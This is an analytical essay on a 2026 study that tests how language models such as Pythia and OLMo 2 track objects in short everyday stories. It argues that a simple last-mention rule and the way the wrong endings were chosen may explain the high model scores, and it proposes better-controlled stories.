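Drożdż and Heilbron argue that solving the boxes task is closer to running a program than to reading, and in August 2026 they published a test made of short stories about someone tidying a room. Pythia, a family of openly available models, reached human accuracy on this test at 410 million parameters, whereas much larger models had failed the boxes task. But the two tests differ in more than style, and a simple rule gives the correct answer to every example printed in the paper.

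### The stories and the two kinds of question

A program writes the stories by filling templates with 6 characters' names, 12 small objects such as a key or a scarf, and 4 places: a bag, a basket, a box and a drawer. The stories have five levels of complexity:

| Level | Objects | Places | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The character puts the object somewhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | The character puts it somewhere, then moves it |
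| 3 | 2 | 3 | Two objects start in the same place and go to different ones |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | The character finds one object while moving another |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | The same, with a fourth object |

A level-4 story, in shortened form, runs like this:

> Mia puts a ring in the box. She notices a coin in the drawer, moves it to the basket and finds a letter there. She puts the letter in the box. She stops to stretch.

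Drożdż and Heilbron ask about a story in two ways. In the free-answer version, the reader completes a sentence such as "The coin is in the" with one word. In the two-choice version, the story can end with Mia later taking the coin from the basket and putting it in the box, or taking it from the box and putting it in the drawer. People choose an ending, and a model is right if it gives the correct ending a higher total probability.

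The 48 human participants were native English speakers recruited online. Each answered 18 questions of each kind about stories from levels 1 to 4 only, because a pilot had shown that level 4 was already demanding. They had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer. Ten extra stories with other kinds of question discouraged them from reading only for locations.

### What people and models scored

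People did well on the simplest stories and clearly worse on the more complex ones:

| | Level 1 | Level 4 | All four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 87.2% | 65.0% | 75.3% |
| Choice of ending | 89.0% | 76.0% | 79.3% |

Each extra level reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 32%. Complex stories are also longer, so Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object the question was about. The object's position in the story had no significant effect on people's accuracy, and the effect of complexity remained.

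Pythia's accuracy at choosing between endings rose steadily from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. OLMo 2, another open family, already scored 88.5% at 1 billion. Like people, these models did worse on complex stories, though the drop shrank with size, from 18 points for the 1-billion OLMo 2 model to 7 points for the 13-billion one. But the 32-billion base model did worse than the 13-billion one. Two larger models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were close to perfect at every level and on both kinds of question.

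Free answers were much harder for the small models. The Pythia models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, scored at or below chance. The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models got 55.3% right at 1 billion parameters, 65.6% at 13 billion and 93.5% at 32 billion. The 13-billion-parameter model scored below the human average of 75.3%, although its score includes level-5 stories, which people didn't see.

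Instruction tuning raised free-answer scores by up to 52.4 points but didn't improve scores for choosing between two endings, where the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that this training helps a model express an ability it already has. That is plausible, but the claim about 410 million parameters applies only to choosing between two endings.

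The human scores also depend on the conditions. People read each story once, under time pressure, and then got the question. Kim and Schuster had proposed a comparison with people who could reread, but Drożdż and Heilbron avoided this because they wanted to study how people keep track of things during ordinary reading. The models therefore outscored people who were working from memory, but people with the page in front of them would probably make few mistakes. The analysis of each task also left out participants who scored below 50% on it, which favoured the human side.

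### Did the boxes task overstate what tracking requires?

Drożdż and Heilbron use these results to challenge the earlier conclusions about model size and code training. In the comparisons by Kim and colleagues, the smallest models that tracked entities reliably had 7 to 13 billion parameters and extensive additional training on code. Pythia 410M is more than ten times smaller, and most of its training data was ordinary language.

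Their explanation is that the boxes task resembles code. Training on code mostly helps with formal tasks, so it may have helped models handle the task's format rather than track entities.

They also admit that their experiment can't settle this. Both Pythia and OLMo 2 had code in their training data, so neither family shows what a model can learn without it. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without code and test both on the stories. For now, the results are good evidence that a model doesn't need specialised training on code to do well on this test, but they don't show that code contributes nothing.

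It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the everyday language, because the two tests differ in several other ways:

| | Boxes task | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is in this box? | Where is this object? |
| Correct answer | The exact list of contents | One place, or the better of two endings |
| Changes before the question | Up to 12 | Up to 4 in the printed examples |
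| Score without tracking | About 14% on affected boxes, for the random baseline | 50% when choosing an ending |

The first row may matter most. A model listing the contents of a box has to find every object that ended up there and leave out any that are no longer there, which is more than it has to do to find a single coin. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking "Where is the coin?" about a boxes story, or "What is in the drawer?" about a story of Mia tidying her room.

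### One sentence is enough

The paper's appendix contains 22 examples, 11 for each kind of question, covering every combination of level and object in the model tests. The counts below come from these examples alone, and the program may have produced other patterns in the full set of 550 stories for each task.

In all 22 printed examples, the last sentence that mentions the object before the question or ending also names the object's final place. In the story about Mia, that is the sentence in which she moves the coin to the basket. The last-mention rule, which also solves the basic boxes task, therefore gives the right answer for all of them. It needs only one sentence here because the question is about a single object.

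Greater complexity adds objects that can confuse a reader, but it doesn't add steps to the chain that leads to the answer. Even at level 5, the queried object moves at most once after the story first places it. In 6 of the 22 examples, including two at level 4 and two at level 5, it stays where it was first placed, so copying that location is enough.

The choice between endings allows an even weaker shortcut. A wrong ending is a good test of updating if the character takes the object from a place where it used to be, because a model that has linked the coin to both the drawer and the basket must work out which link is current. Only 2 of the 11 wrong endings do this. In the other 9, the character takes the object from somewhere it has never been. A model can reject those just by linking the object to the places named in the same sentences, without tracking the order of events.

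The table applies four rules to the place from which the character takes the object:

| Prefer the ending in which that place... | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| is where the object's last mention puts it | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| shares a sentence with the object | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| appears later in the story | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| appears more often in the story | 6 | 5 | 0 |

A model that followed the second rule and guessed in the undecided cases would score 91% on average (10 out of 11). If the program chose the wrong place at random from the three alternatives, the model would score about 88% on the full set. Pythia 12B scored 89.6%. A model can therefore score high on this test with binding alone, without updating.

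This doesn't mean that Pythia uses the rule. A model that applied it perfectly would do worst at level 2, where the printed wrong ending uses the object's earlier place, but the models' accuracy fell as complexity rose. A model might still apply the rule imperfectly and confuse more objects in the longer stories. Separate scores for the endings that use an object's earlier place would help distinguish these possibilities. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 almost certainly do more than apply the rule, since they also gave the right place in free answers, where an object's old and new places were both possible.

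#### Places that the story never mentions

Four of the 11 wrong endings name a place that doesn't appear in the story. A model might assign such an ending a lower probability simply because the word is new to the story.

Language models do have a preference of this kind. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested ten models on short Dutch texts. In one, Megan eats a pear but doesn't eat an apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. Although this makes no sense, the models gave the final "apple" a higher probability than in a version that had mentioned only pears. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, measured the probability of a word in a new sentence after a block of 30 copies of that word. In four models, including OLMo 2 7B, the probability was between 4% and 26% with the block and below 0.1% without it. Normal prose doesn't repeat a word 30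 times in a row, but the experiment shows how strongly earlier text can affect a word's probability.

This problem is fairly limited in the printed stories. In two of the four cases, the right ending names the same unmentioned place as the destination, so the two effects may largely cancel out. In the other two, at levels 1 and 2, the wrong ending names one more unmentioned place than the right one. The destinations shouldn't affect the result, because nothing in the story determines where the character puts the object next, but they differ between the two endings and their probabilities count towards the total.

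A simple improvement would be to give both endings the same destination and use only places that the story has mentioned. Testing an untrained model, as Bylinina did, would also help to find biases caused by the length of the endings or by common words. On her carefully balanced test of what objects look like, untrained models scored between 49% and 51%, as they should. Pythia 70M's 53.5% on the stories suggests that the stories have no large bias of that sort. This check would not detect a preference for words already in the text if models acquire it only during training.

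### What the controls exclude

Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects in the stories to test whether models were relying on typical locations, such as keys in boxes. One version used invented words such as "kel" and "pothlard", and another used unlikely things, including a squid, a volcano and happiness. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original in every model family. The invented words did affect the models' predictions, since the models gave those stories a probability at least 10¹⁷ times lower.

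This is convincing evidence that the models aren't relying on guesses based on typical locations. It doesn't show whether they use the last-mention rule, which works as well for a kel as for a key. If the last sentence about the kel puts it in the drawer, the rule gives the drawer as the answer. The places also kept their ordinary names, so these versions don't test whether the models assign a place a lower probability because the story hasn't mentioned it.

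Varying the position of the queried object has a similar limit. It prevents a reader from always succeeding by remembering the end of the story, but the last sentence about an object can be anywhere in the text. The control is also weaker at level 4, because in all six printed level-4 stories the first and third objects end up in the same place, which is also the last place mentioned. Someone who remembered only that place would be right about two of the three objects. People's free answers at this level were 65.0% correct, which is close to two in three. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes the absence of a recency effect harder to interpret.

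### Stories that balance the mentions

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) controlled the wording of everyday stories more tightly. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* used 192 passages in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Every passage mentions both places exactly twice, so counting mentions isn't enough to answer correctly. Linking the object to a place isn't enough either, because the object has been in both. The set also balances which place is mentioned first and which is mentioned last.

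The passages test whether a reader can work out what a character believes. If David watches Marta move the wine from the garage to the fridge, he should look for it in the fridge, but if he was out, he should look in the garage. People got 82.7% right, and the best of 41 models got 74.5%. A model can fail this task even if it tracks the wine correctly, because it must also infer where David thinks the wine is.

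The passages in which David sees the move are closer to a plain tracking test. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, report separate scores for them. When the passage ended with David going to get the wine, without saying what he "thinks", the results were:

| Model | Correct place |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 57.7% |
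| Pythia 12B | 68.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 54.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 78.1% |

OLMo 2 1B scored barely above chance here, but 88.5% on the tidying stories. The comparison is imperfect because these figures are averages over versions of each model saved during training, and the finished models may have done better. The passages here also involve two people and what each of them knows. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of wrong answers considerably affected scores on the tidying stories.

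Rivière and colleagues also asked OLMo 2 13B directly where the object was at the end of the story, and it generally answered this better than questions about beliefs. But when they asked who had put the object in its original place, the model tended to name the person who moved it later. It could apparently track where the object was without correctly tracking the events.

Balancing the mentions still doesn't stop a model from using the last-mention rule. "Marta moves the wine into the fridge" states where the wine is now, so a model can answer from that sentence if it can distinguish the fridge from the garage the wine came from.

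### A story with unnamed contents

The trade-off between natural text and control over shortcuts is less severe here than with existing texts, because a program writes the stories and can control every sentence. Their weaknesses come mainly from the choice of questions and wrong endings. The everyday setting doesn't require either, and the same setting could include moves that don't name the objects, as in Kim and Schuster's MoveContents version:

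> Mia puts the key in the bag and the coin in the drawer. She tips everything from the bag into the basket. Then she empties the basket into the box. Finally, she tips everything from the drawer into the bag. The key is in the

The key is in the box, but a reader has to connect both moves to work that out. Following only the first move gives the basket. Three shortcuts give the bag, which is also wrong, because the last sentence that names the key puts it there, and the bag is both the last place mentioned and the one mentioned most often.

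The right ending would have Mia take the key from the box and put it on the table. The wrong ending would change only "box" to "basket", where the key has also been. Across the whole set, the right and wrong places would have to be equally likely to be mentioned first, last and most often.

Each story would also need a second version that names the objects in every move ("She moves the key from the bag to the basket"). The events and the answer would be the same, but the last-mention rule would work only in the second version. A model that did well on the second versions and badly on the originals would probably be relying on the rule. If Pythia 410M did equally well on both, that would be much stronger evidence that small models can track entities in ordinary language.

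Such stories can stay natural if they are short. People empty bags into boxes, or put a key in a bag and carry the bag into another room. A dozen of these moves in a row would sound as artificial as the boxes task, so a test like this would suit chains of two or three steps. Human participants should take it both with and without the text in view, to separate mistakes in following the events from failures of memory.
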